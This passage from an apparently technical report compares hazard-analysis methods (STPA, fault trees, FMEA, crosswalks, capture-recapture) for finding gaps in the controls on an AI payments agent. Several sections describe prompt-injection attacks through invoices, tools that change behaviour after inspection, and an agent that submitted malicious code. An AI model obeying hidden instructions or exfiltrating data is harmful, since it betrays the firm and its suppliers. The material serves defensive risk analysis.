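The estimate could have been challenged at the time. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. Haddon-Cave thought the burst duct should have been a "wake up call".

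The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew the most about leaks. None of them helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed, according to Haddon-Cave (2017) in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

The design had also become dangerous in stages. The manufacturers fitted the original hot pipe around 1969, a second duct that drew on it around 1979, and permanent mid-air refuelling equipment around 1989. Haddon-Cave considers all three design flaws. The refuelling equipment supplied the fuel and the much older pipe supplied the heat, so an engineer who reviewed only the latest change could have missed the combination. The wholesaler's change management section has the same weakness.

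Simple methods could have found this hazard. At the handover in 2004, somebody could have counted the open entries and refused to sign until there were none. Once the project team had rated H73 "Tolerable", a count would have missed it because the entry looked finished, but a small fault tree would still have helped. A disastrous fire in that compartment needs fuel, a hot pipe, and no way to put the fire out. That last condition always held, and Haddon-Cave complains that the safety case never addressed it. Safety therefore depended on keeping fuel away from the pipe, in an old aircraft with a record of leaks.

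Haddon-Cave believes that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This is more convincing than most claims about what might have been, because BAE Systems had already recorded the hazard. But it holds only if the Ministry of Defence, which was under heavy pressure to cut costs, would have paid for the repair or grounded the fleet.

### What the Nimrod inquiry changed

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and to have the armed forces write their own with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to conclude that it is.

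His complaints about length also apply to gap checks. He found that safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and a coverage score does much the same. A firm that files a list of 250 scenarios, like the one Carlucci and colleagues got from a language model, without reading it repeats the Ministry of Defence's mistake in 2004, when the fatal hazard was recorded in a document that nobody had studied.

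He also found that auditors checked whether people had followed the process for writing a safety case, but not whether the safety case was any good. A former railway inspector had told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The armed forces' current manual on the subject, *MASSC Issue 3*, partly addresses this. In a worked example, it discusses the claim that an aircraft's operating orders are written to reduce its hazards. It notes that this claim assumes somebody has identified all the credible hazards, and it calls for that assumption to be justified elsewhere in the safety case. The wholesaler's standard has no column for assumptions. Recording them would let an auditor question them, even though some might be false.

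### Hindsight

These gaps must have been harder to see at the time than they are now. For example, JPL's board writes that "in hindsight" the lander's software shouldn't have read the sensors at all above 40 metres. The engineers had it start early because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other missions, and this precaution helped to create a new hazard.

Investigators also know which entry on a long list turned out to matter. The board found several other weaknesses in the lander's design that could have destroyed it, and the experts with the fault tree had to divide their attention between all of them before a fixed arrival date. The Senate committee's staff could pick out the FireEye alerts because they knew what the alerts meant. They don't say how many other alerts Target's staff received that month. Ignoring these was negligent if there were ten others,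 but much easier to understand if there were tens of thousands, in which case the remedy would be a better filter as well as a stricter rule.

Investigations don't always find the cause, either. Two small probes travelled to Mars with the lander and disappeared on the same day. The same board investigated their loss but could do no more than list four plausible causes. Few people use the probes to teach engineers about safety, because their loss has no clear explanation. Readers of famous cases therefore overestimate how often an inquiry can identify the one missing safeguard.

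### Cases that nobody investigates

People study these cases because something went badly wrong, so the cases can't show how often a catalogue fails. Suppose that 1,000 retailers follow a security standard and thieves break into 10 of them in a year, while thieves break into 50 of another 1,000 that don't follow it. A researcher who investigated only the 10 breaches would find a gap or a broken rule in every one, and might conclude that the standard was useless. Comparing the two groups would show that the retailers that followed it had 80% fewer breaches. Even if these numbers were real, they wouldn't prove that the standard caused the difference, since companies that follow standards may be more cautious in other ways.

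Safeguards rarely leave a record when they work. If one of the lander's sensors had stuck on during the flight, the software would have ignored it and the lander could still have landed safely using the other two. No board would have investigated, and nobody would now cite the check for stuck sensors as a success.

Near misses are the main exception. In one UK AI Security Institute test, an outside maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code. The case is useful because it includes both a safeguard that failed to contain the agent and a different organisation's safeguard that worked. The burst duct in 2004 was also a near miss, and the RAF had almost two years to learn from it.

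The quality of the evidence also varies. Haddon-Cave had two years and the support of the Secretary of State for Defence. JPL appointed the board that investigated its own mission, though the board included people from industry and universities. The Senate committee's staff relied largely on journalists, some of whom used unnamed sources.

For someone choosing a method, the most serious problem is hindsight. After an accident, it is easy to claim that a fault tree or a control diagram would have found the hazard, because the analyst already knows where to look. JPL's fault tree is valuable evidence because experts drew it before the landing. It listed the hazard without the help of hindsight, but it did not prevent the crash. A fairer test of the other methods would be to give analysts the documents as they stood before an accident, without telling them what happened, and count the hazards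 they find.

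## Which method finds more gaps, and at what cost?

A few researchers have come fairly close to this test by having people analyse the same system with different methods and counting what each method found. The usual claim from this work is that STPA finds more. STPA came first in the best-known experiment, though the margin is hard to interpret, and in a later case study it led by 22 hazards to 21.

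Both studies include *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which analysts examine how each part of a system could fail and how that failure would affect the whole. They often score each failure by multiplying ratings for its severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. With five-point scales, the scores run from 1 to 125.

An FMEA of the wholesaler might have a row for the invoice summary that the approver and the monitor share. Anyone who asked what happens when the summary is wrong would see that both checks fail at once. But FMEA covers one failure at a time, so it tends to miss accidents that require two failures together. It would also miss the 100 minutes, because every part is working.

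### Nine lists from 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They split the students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, on a different system each time: a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. The students had two hours of training in each method, then two hours to write safety requirements for the software with it.

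| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The groups using STPA wrote nearly twice as many requirements as those using fault trees, in about a third more time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measure efficiency by time alone, and so call STPA less efficient. Per minute, though, the STPA groups wrote roughly 45% more requirements than the fault tree groups and 10% more than the FMEA groups. They might have written more in a longer session. The published average, median and spread of the STPA times are consistent with group times of 112, 115 and 120 minutes, so one group seems to have used its full two hours.

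The first column shows only which method produced the longest lists of requirements. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it "recall", which normally means the share of all existing items that a method finds. Nobody knew how many requirements there were to find, so the researchers divided each method's count by the total from all three methods. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which can happen only if no two groups ever wrote the same requirement for a system, or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. The second seems much more likely, since three groups studying the same train door would surely agree on something. A group could also lengthen its list by splitting one requirement into two.

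The second column avoids this problem by counting types of requirement, such as those about missing feedback, and STPA's lead over FMEA shrinks to 7 percentage points. The paper's text gives medians instead, 30% for fault trees and 60% for FMEA. Some of the types came from a NASA guidebook and others from Leveson's own list of control flaws, so the marking scheme partly resembled what the STPA groups had just learned.

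In other ways the experiment was fair. Every group used all three methods, so an unusually good group would have helped each method equally. Training was the same length for each method. The few students with earlier experience knew fault trees or FMEA, which should have put STPA at a disadvantage. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner didn't invent STPA, although a member of their research group was developing software for it.

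The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, but the comparison used only nine lists, three for each method. The researchers counted and sorted the requirements themselves. They did not grade the requirements by seriousness, so one about a warning light could count as much as one about the brakes.

### Two analysts and a car

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues used two experienced people, instead of 21 students, to analyse a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier study. Beer then did an FMEA from the same documents, without reading the earlier results. They estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time, but they hadn't measured the time precisely.

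Sulaman found 22 hazards with STPA and Beer found 21 with FMEA. According to the paper's text, 13 of these were the same, which would leave 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. But the paper's table of matches shows 11 that only STPA found, because two of Sulaman's hazards were broad enough to match two of Beer's each, so 13 of Beer's hazards match only 11 of Sulaman's. For example, Sulaman had a single entry for miscalculating the vehicle's status and the risk of collision, while Beer had one for the risk and another for the speed of the object ahead. Since the totals differ by only one, how finely each analyst split entries could have determined which method found more hazards.

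The two lists together contained 30 distinct hazards, and each list left out more than a quarter of them. Sulaman and colleagues had only one analyst per method, so they couldn't tell whether the methods or the analysts caused the difference. Two people using the same method might have differed just as much.

Of the 11 hazards that only STPA found, Sulaman rated 7 as catastrophic, 3 as moderate and 1 as negligible. The three moderate ones all describe the car braking unnecessarily, each because of a different faulty signal. Someone counting hazards by outcome might have treated them as one.

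Beer's extra hazards were serious too. In one, the brakes fail to switch from automatic to manual control. It scored 80 out of 125, the highest in the FMEA. The STPA analyst missed it, although STPA should be good at finding problems with hand-offs between a machine and a driver. In another, an attacker poses as one of the car's measuring devices. Beer gave this the top severity rating, but it seemed so unlikely that it scored only 15, and a firm that worked down the list by score might never reach it.

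STPA was better at identifying causes. The causes Sulaman found with it were more detailed and regularly included late signals, while Beer's covered communication problems for only some of the hazards. For a catalogue with time limits in several sections, covering late signals may matter more than finding one extra hazard.

### Who did the comparing

Sulaman and colleagues wanted an independent comparison because STPA's developers had been involved in the earlier ones, two of which they describe. In one, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station, STPA found all the causes that the official fault trees had found, and more. In the other, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, STPA produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses.

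Both results could well be right. But an analyst who re-examines a finished analysis will usually find something, whatever the method. To show that STPA was responsible for the extra findings, someone would also have had to give a fresh team the same amount of time to draw new fault trees. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, this time over functional hazard analysis, which starts from what a system is supposed to do.

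Neither the Stuttgart students nor Sulaman and Beer used a checklist or a crosswalk, so their results don't show how much STPA would add for a firm that had already matched its threats to its controls. They also analysed machines rather than lists of safeguards. Evidence that covers attacks is limited too. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* counts only a few empirical comparisons of methods that deal with safety and security together.

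### Nuclear power plants

Members of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, were replacing old plant controls with digital ones. Their engineers complained that the traditional analyses worked less well on the new equipment, so EPRI compared methods.

EPRI presented its comparison to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in September 2013. In the transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), EPRI's Ray Torok explains that analysts using FMEA spend effort on many small failures that don't affect safety. He suggested using a top-down method first, to decide which parts deserve an FMEA. The idea is sensible, though Torok was only guessing when he said it might cut a 1,000-page analysis to 100 pages ("I don't know"). The transcript lists a John Thomas, presumably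 Leveson's co-author on the STPA handbook, among EPRI's representatives, so this comparison wasn't fully independent of STPA's developers either.

EPRI's *Digital Systems Engineering Framework* credits STPA with finding unsafe commands in digital systems, and fault trees with finding random hardware failures and showing how much each one matters. In follow-up work, EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories judged a range of methods against six criteria, including whether a method finds new kinds of failure and whether it ranks risks. Williams and Clark report in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees* that EPRI and Sandia found no single method was enough. STPA and fault trees had both done well, so EPRI and Sandia combined the two.

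In the combined method, the analyst does an STPA and then adds the unsafe commands to a fault tree as causes. Williams and Clark, who work at Sandia, tried this on a small laboratory rig that pumps water through a cooling tank. The top event was the tank draining. An ordinary fault tree had 7 basic events and the combined one had 30, which produced 176 cut sets:

| Causes in the cut set | Number |
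|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 12 |
| Hardware failures and unsafe commands | 68 |
| Unsafe commands only | 96 |

(The text also gives 120 for the last group, but only 96 fits the total.) Many of the new entries are variations on one wrong instruction, such as "open the valve", coming from different devices, so the old tree didn't necessarily miss more than 90% of the danger. The more useful discovery was that either the operator's computer or a network switch could drain the tank without any other part going wrong. The engineers could also leave the fan controller out of further work on this hazard, since it had no effect on the water level.

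The combination would help the wholesaler too. An ordinary fault tree cannot include the 100 minutes because nothing has failed. After an STPA, the analyst could add "the team revokes the credentials after minute 20" as a cause and look for a control that prevents it.

### Learning the method

In the Stuttgart experiment, STPA took only 28 minutes longer than a fault tree analysis, but most of the effort may go into learning to do it well beforehand. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, reports on seminars and workshops for 59 NRC staff. Those who attended every session met the learning objectives. Participants also found real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked.

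Thomas helped develop STPA and led the project, so the favourable main findings are unsurprising. A separate section by the staff is more cautious. The staff worried that the quality of an STPA depends on who does it, and the NRC had no criteria for judging whether an analyst was competent. They also wanted practice on a real project before reviewing a power company's analysis.

Thomas agrees that reading about STPA isn't enough and that people need practice with an expert. The seminars were only an introduction, and a full course takes 80 hours. Training two people would take the wholesaler 160 hours, or four working weeks, before they started the analysis. A bank with 200 agents could spread that time across all of them, but a firm with one agent might do better to hire an expert for a few days.

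### Google's pilot

Google's pilot better shows how much effort STPA takes in a working company. Two engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of Google's services, and they found defects. According to the original account, which Mylius quotes, finding these defects early "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If both engineers worked half-time, the pilot took about five months of one person's time, which is very little for a company of Google's size.

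The claim about incidents was made in hindsight. Having the right defect on the list would not have been enough to prevent an outage, just as having the right entry in JPL's fault tree was not enough to save Mars Polar Lander. Somebody would also have had to pick out that defect beforehand, persuade a busy team that it was urgent, and fix it properly.

A fuller account would also include the major incidents STPA would not have prevented, the time spent on defects that never caused trouble, and an estimate of what the same two engineers could have found in five months by reading old incident reports. The pilot is better evidence for Mylius's point that STPA can be tried with few resources.

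### STPA by language model

If analysts' time is the main cost, a language model could reduce it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, released in July, in which language models do most of an STPA. Ordinary software creates a blank entry for each combination of a command and one of the four types of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each entry with an unsafe case or explain why none applies, so it can't skip any, but its answers may still be nonsense.

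The software then checks the text for faults such as vague wording, missing links and references to standards that it can't verify. It won't email the report or turn it into a PDF until an engineer clears the errors or gives a written reason for overriding them.

The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. At five minutes each, an engineer would need about 15 hours to review 183. Much of the engineer's work therefore shifts from writing entries to reading them, and a tired engineer may approve a plausible entry they would never have written.

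Tetteh and colleagues point out that such a tool can itself cause harm, and they applied STPA to it. They found, for example, that somebody could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system, and that the model behind the tool could change without anyone recording it. They derived 8 rules for running the tool from hazards like these and added them to 21 rules for the analyses it writes.

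They then had the tool analyse its own design, to see whether it would arrive at the same rules. A strong pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 18 of the 21 and all 8. A weaker pair recovered 12 and 3. This suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, but the test has two weaknesses:

- A rule counted as recovered if a search found certain words in the output, so a passing mention could earn full credit. When Tetteh and colleagues had a language model judge the same thing, its agreement with the word search gave a kappa of only 0.39.
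- The tool's instructions already contained the rules. This would make the result almost worthless, except that in a separate test the tool turned up the most hazards of this kind when it had no rules at all.

Tetteh and colleagues also admit that an early, more impressive result disappeared when they repeated the test with the randomness removed. In another experiment, the 21 rules raised the tool's average safety score on 20 hostile prompts by 79%, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. This is good evidence that the rules make the tool behave more carefully, but not that they help it find more hazards.

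Comparing the work of several models was also difficult. An early version of the tool matched entries by their labels and reported 100% disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching by shared words was better but still missed many pairs with the same meaning. Anyone who counts what two methods or models have in common faces this problem, as Sulaman and Beer did with their 11 or 13 shared hazards.

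### ThreatForest

*ThreatForest*, from a team at Amazon Web Services, builds attack trees automatically. It reads an application's source code, lists threats, draws a tree for each one, and suggests defences. It also matches every step in a tree to a public catalogue of attack techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK. This matching is a crosswalk, so its results are relevant to anyone who wants to automate one.

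The team tried it on seven sample applications, including a travel booking service and a healthcare system. It produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models scored the threats, trees and defences between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1, but considered only 29% of the matches defensible.

The problem was the small matching model, which looked for techniques described in similar language. When the team had a large model do the entire analysis in one go, 63% of the matches were defensible. That is a big improvement, but a crosswalk with more than a third of its matches wrong could still hide many gaps. The large model's threats and trees were also about as good as ThreatForest's, or better, when the panel judged them one at a time, but ThreatForest's coverage was broader and more even.

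The language models on the panel gave closely matching scores, and the team added a check that could only lower a score, to guard against overly generous ratings. Human experts also reviewed results. But scores like these can't reveal an attack that both the tool and its judges missed.

ThreatForest is also limited in finding hand-off gaps because it starts from code. The wholesaler's code would include the agent's 60-minute credentials but not the cybersecurity team's 30 minutes to respond. The tool pauses at three points so that people can correct its work, and somebody could mention the team then, but only if they knew the team's response time mattered.

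### The three methods side by side

The table compares the three methods for someone checking a control catalogue. In the last row, only the two student times are directly comparable.

| | Crosswalk | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Two lists, and a written rule for what counts as a match | One unwanted event, and people who know how the system works | The losses, a diagram of commands and feedback, and people who know how the system works |
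| **Gaps it finds** | Topics that the catalogue leaves out | Combinations of causes with no control, and single faults that defeat two checks | Missing or late commands, missing feedback, circular duties, and safeguards that cause harm |
| **Gaps it misses** | Threats not on the list, and duties that don't add up across sections | Other unwanted events, and delays or loops in which nothing has failed | Anyone left off the diagram, and circumstances that nobody thinks of |
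| **Effort reported** | No measured time; 10 threats against 1,000 detailed items take 10,000 judgements | 88 minutes for students (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner) | 116 minutes for students (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner); five months part-time for two Google engineers (Mylius); 80 hours for a full course (Thomas) |

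## When is a gap check complete enough to rely on?

Whichever method the wholesaler chooses, the resulting list of gaps doesn't show how many the analysts missed. Somebody still has to decide whether to stop looking and let the agent pay suppliers.

### Complete relative to what?

Analysts can show that a check is complete relative to a written list or model. For example, a judge can consider every row of a threat list, software can find every minimal cut set in a fault tree, and an STPA analyst can consider all four types of unsafe control action for every command on a diagram. But the list, tree or diagram may leave something out, and there is no master list of the world's hazards to compare it with, so checking cannot prove that a catalogue has no gaps.

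Once the firm has repaired its standard, it can defend a weaker claim, such as "If a fault shows up in our data and the bank's systems are working, full compliance stops all payments within 20 minutes." The claim has explicit assumptions, which exclude the well-forged invoice, and a drill could disprove it.

The claim applies to any fault that shows up in the data, whatever the cause. A payments agent has only a handful of hazards but practically endless threats, so a control that works against a hazard regardless of its cause makes the firm less dependent on a complete list of threats. For example, the bank could hold further payments from the agent after every 80 until a person had compared a sample with the original invoices. At 1,900 payments a day, that would mean about 24 checks a day. The check would protect the firm even against threats nobody had thought of, as long as the sample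 revealed the fault.

It wouldn't help the bakery much, which one wrong payment could ruin. A firm that hadn't listed the bakery's loss wouldn't notice this, so a missing loss or hazard usually weakens a check more than a missing threat does.

### A combined procedure

The methods can be combined in five steps:

1. List the losses, hazards and safety constraints without looking at the catalogue.
2. For each constraint, find the relevant controls and ask whether full compliance would guarantee it.
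3. For each control, find the hazard it protects against.
4. Compare the sections with one another. Add up time limits that follow one after another, and look for anything that several controls depend on.
5. Give every constraint an owner.

The analysts should first write their own list of threats, before any reading, because people who have just studied a catalogue's six sections tend to think of hazards that fit them. They should still talk to the people who run the system. Published threat lists are useful too, but mainly afterwards, to jog the analysts' memories.

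For the wholesaler, the second and fifth steps might produce this:

| Constraint | Relevant controls | What is missing | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment leaves more than 20 minutes after a fault begins. | Monitoring, incident response, access | A limit on the total time, and a duty to stop the agent | Finance director |
| Stopping the agent never leaves a payment unrecorded. | None | The whole control | Software engineers |
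| The agent stays off until somebody has confirmed the repair. | Change management | A check before restarting, even if nobody has changed the agent | Release manager |
| A supplier whose payment went astray hears about it and gets its money within a day. | None | The whole control | Accounts staff |

The third step can reveal a hazard that the analysts forgot. None of these constraints explains why the agent may use only approved tools. One good reason is that hidden instructions in an invoice could make the agent email the supplier register, with everybody's bank details, to a stranger. The analysts had thought only about payments, so they should add this hazard to their list. Deleting the control because it addressed no listed hazard would have removed a safeguard against this leak.

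For the fourth step, the analysts ask each owner which people, data and software their control needs, then look for repeats. They would find that the approver and the monitor use the same invoice summary. They might also find that one IT administrator is the only person who knows how to carry out three of the six controls.

An owner needs enough authority to enforce the constraint. The finance director could tell the IT department to make a credential expire sooner, but the product team could only request it.

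### The omission check in ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001

Two management standards from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) follow a similar order. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI.

The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 (2022) requires an organisation to assess its risks and determine all the controls it needs. The organisation then compares these controls with a reference list, Annex A, to "verify that no necessary controls have been omitted". It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, with reasons for including each control and for leaving out any Annex A control. The organisation can design its own controls or take them from any source, and Annex A is "not exhaustive", according to a note in the standard.

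ISO/IEC 42001 has almost the same wording. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the standard unchanged. Annex A lists 38 controls, and the organisation must also determine whether it needs others.

Under 27001, each risk has an owner, who approves the plan for treating it and accepts whatever risk remains. Under 42001, "designated management" does both. But 42001 explicitly requires the organisation to verify that its treatment plan works, and one of its controls is to allocate responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers, its customers and others.

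The comparison with the annex is a crosswalk, so it can miss the same things as other crosswalks. The International Accreditation Forum runs the arrangement under which countries recognise one another's certificates. Its *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) says the comparison "might not lead to the discovery" of a control an organisation has accidentally omitted.

If the wholesaler compared its six sections with the 42001 annex, it would find at least one real gap. The annex calls for a way for interested parties to report harm from an AI system, and the wholesaler has no such process for its suppliers. The annex also calls for a plan to tell users about incidents, but the bakery isn't a user. None of the 38 controls explicitly requires a way to stop a running system, so the comparison probably wouldn't reveal that nobody is required to stop the agent.

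It wouldn't reveal the 100 minutes either. Both standards require a management system to include the organisation's processes "and their interactions", and a good auditor could use that phrase to ask how the three time limits interact. But neither standard specifically requires anyone to add them up. The combined procedure therefore differs from the ISO one mainly in its fourth step.

### Estimating what both teams missed

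Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting how many of the next catch have marks. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and the same arithmetic can estimate the number of gaps in a control catalogue.

Suppose two teams check a catalogue separately. One finds 20 gaps, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, so it seems to find about two-thirds of the gaps. Its own 20 would then be two-thirds of the total:

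total ≈ 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different gaps between them, so about 5 remain.

That 5 is a rough estimate. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer a range to a single number. One common formula gives a 95% range here of 25, the number already found, to about 36, so between 0 and about 11 gaps could remain even if the method's assumptions hold.

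The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every gap is equally easy to find, which often isn't true. Suppose there are 40 gaps. Twenty are obvious, like a missing deadline, and each team finds 18 of them. The other 20 are subtle, like a half-finished batch of payments, and each team finds only 2. Each team reports 20 gaps, and 16 of these, nearly all obvious, appear on both lists, so the teams have found 24 between them. The formula estimates a total of 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25 gaps, which suggests that only one remains when there are actually 16.

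The estimate is too low because both teams overlooked the same kind of gap. This can happen even if the teams never communicate, for instance if all their members trained in computer security and none has worked in an accounts department.

Teams that divide up the work cause the opposite error. If one studies the software and the other the staff, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be far too high. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes a case with no overlap, in which the tool that had built a piece of work detected almost none of its false citations and arithmetic errors, while a second tool detected nearly all of them.

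Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a document or program. The method's assumptions don't fully hold there either. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report that the resulting estimates are too low, and they propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

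Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most evaluations recommend Mh-JK, a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others. Its simplest form, for two teams, adds half the number of gaps that only one team found to the number found altogether. In the example with 40 gaps, the teams found 24 altogether, including 8 that only one team found, so the estimate is 24 + 8 ÷ 2 = 28. This is closer than 25 but still far below 40. Ahrefors and colleagues also wanted more experience of using the method in practice.

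The teams need to agree which of their gaps are the same before they count the overlap. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents. Two people separately listed the attacks. One list had 280 entries and the other had 251, with 164 labels in common. From these counts, the formula would give a total of about 429. But after the team settled which entries to merge, split or drop, the final list had 284. Much of the apparent disagreement was about whether to count something as one attack or several.

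They also need to keep separate lists until both have finished. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out the three counts required: the defects only the first inspector found, those only the second found, and those both found. A firm that merged the lists along the way couldn't recover these counts.

The safest use of the method is to decide whether to keep looking for gaps. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that many defects found by only one inspector suggest that many others remain. If the wholesaler's estimate of remaining gaps is 5, the wholesaler should look again and treat 5 as closer to a minimum than a best guess. An estimate near zero is much weaker evidence for stopping than an estimate of 5 is for continuing.

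A small firm can't easily assemble four teams. Four copies of the same language model would be cheap, but they would tend to miss the same gaps. An accountant, an engineer and someone from a supplier would probably do better, especially if they used different methods.

### A mapped control and a tested one

A control can match a hazard perfectly on paper and fail when somebody tries it. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairs in which a source explicitly links a safeguard to an attack, and recorded how well each had done in tests:

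| Evidence that the safeguard works against the attack | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not evaluated | 382 | 58% |
| Limited | 139 | 21% |
| Partial | 107 | 16% |
| Strong | 32 | 5% |

Someone who built a crosswalk from these sources could honestly tick all 660 pairs, though only about 1 in 20 has strong evidence behind it. "Not evaluated" means only that the source didn't test the safeguard against that attack, so the safeguard may still work. "Limited" is more worrying, because it means that someone tested the safeguard and found the protection weak, indirect or easy to break. For example, when an attacker planted false documents for an agent to look up, both filters tested gave only limited protection.

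The ratings of strong, partial and limited involve judgement, and the agreement figures for the main fields don't include them. The two coders agreed on the type of safeguard only 69% of the time (kappa 0.41) before they settled their differences.

The review is little help with the wholesaler's worst gaps. Of the 452 safeguards it lists, 388 are meant to prevent or detect an attack and only 2 deal with recovery. The wholesaler most needs controls for after something has gone wrong, such as restarting the agent safely and paying the bakery. Truong-Le and colleagues also left out ordinary model errors, such as misreading an invoice.

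*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compares the threats researchers have described with those they have tested. Baek and colleagues sorted the threats from 66 studies into 32 families, then closely examined 22 studies that had carried out attacks and published at least some of their materials. Of these, 16 tested only single agents and 7 tested a defence. Human oversight and attacks that persist between sessions got less attention than hidden instructions and misused tools. Baek and colleagues caution that these findings describe the studies they selected, and that other research may fill some of the gaps.

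They also distinguish three levels at which an attack can succeed, which is useful for reading test results. Suppose an invoice contains hidden text telling the payments agent to use a criminal's account:

- at the level of the model, the text changes what the model writes
- at the level of the agent, the agent decides to pay the criminal
- at the level of the system, the money leaves the bank

Before relying on a test, the firm should ask which kind of success the test measured. A filter that halves the first kind might not reduce the third if the attacker can send twice as many invoices. The register of approved suppliers might have no effect on the first kind and still stop the payment.

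Tests of the underlying model cannot replace tests of the firm's own controls. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, matched 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to ten kinds of risk. None has robustness as its main target, though seven touch on it. Robustness includes behaving consistently when the input changes slightly and keeping one error from spreading through later steps. The wholesaler needs something close to this when a supplier changes its invoices.

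The number of benchmarks for a risk can also be misleading. Nine of the 40 benchmarks focus on systems with several agents, more than on any other risk. But all nine give the agents a fixed set of tools in a sandbox, and none tests how one agent's failure spreads to others in a working system. Of all 40 benchmarks, 34 use sandboxes and only one uses live systems.

Li and colleagues then ran or collected results for twelve models on four of the benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest at refusing harmful requests, but in a test of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded against them essentially every time. Grok 4.20 ranked last at refusing harmful requests but best on the hidden-instructions test. The four rankings agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

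That figure probably exaggerates the disagreement. On one of the four benchmarks, 10 of the 11 models in the calculation scored exactly zero, so that benchmark barely ranked them. The benchmarks also measure different risks, and how well a model resists them can vary from one risk to another. Still, a supplier's high score on one benchmark is poor evidence about a threat that the benchmark doesn't test.

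The wholesaler should therefore record separately whether each control is in the standard, whether staff have put it in place, and whether anyone has tested it. The experts on Mars Polar Lander accepted a description of a control when they needed a test. To test the 20-minute constraint, staff could feed invoices with a new layout to a copy of the system and time how long it takes to stop.

Passing one drill isn't enough. Even if the system passes 30 independent drills in a row, its true failure rate could be nearly 10%, because a system that fails one time in ten has about a 4% chance of passing all 30. The drills should also cover whole sequences of actions, since several payments can be harmful together even if each is allowed on its own.

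### When to check again

Both ISO standards call for new risk assessments at planned intervals or "when significant changes are proposed or occur". Neither clause defines "significant", so the firm should decide in advance what counts. These changes would justify at least a partial check:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or an update from the supplier | The £10,000 threshold, and any test on the old model | Tests, and the search for shared weaknesses |
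| A new or updated tool | The list of commands on the control diagram | The four types of unsafe control action for that tool |
| A new delegation right, such as letting the agent edit the supplier register | The register as an independent check on the agent | The diagram, and every constraint that relies on the register |
| A faster agent | The 20-minute limit | The sum of the time limits |
| An incident or near miss | The list of hazards, or an assumption about a control | The trace for that hazard, and a search for similar gaps |

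The faster agent is easy to overlook because it may go wrong no more often than before. But when it did, at 8 payments a minute instead of 4, it would make 80 wrong payments in 10 minutes, so the firm would have half as long to stop it before it made the same number of wrong payments.

Companies need to check tools after approving them as well as before. Truong-Le and colleagues describe attacks in which a tool behaves well during inspection and changes after a company starts using it. The company can catch some of these changes by keeping a record of what it tested. Baek and colleagues recommend recording the versions of the model and tools, the permissions, the agent's starting memory and the arrangement of any other agents. If any of these changes, the company can look up which controls depended on it and recheck only those.

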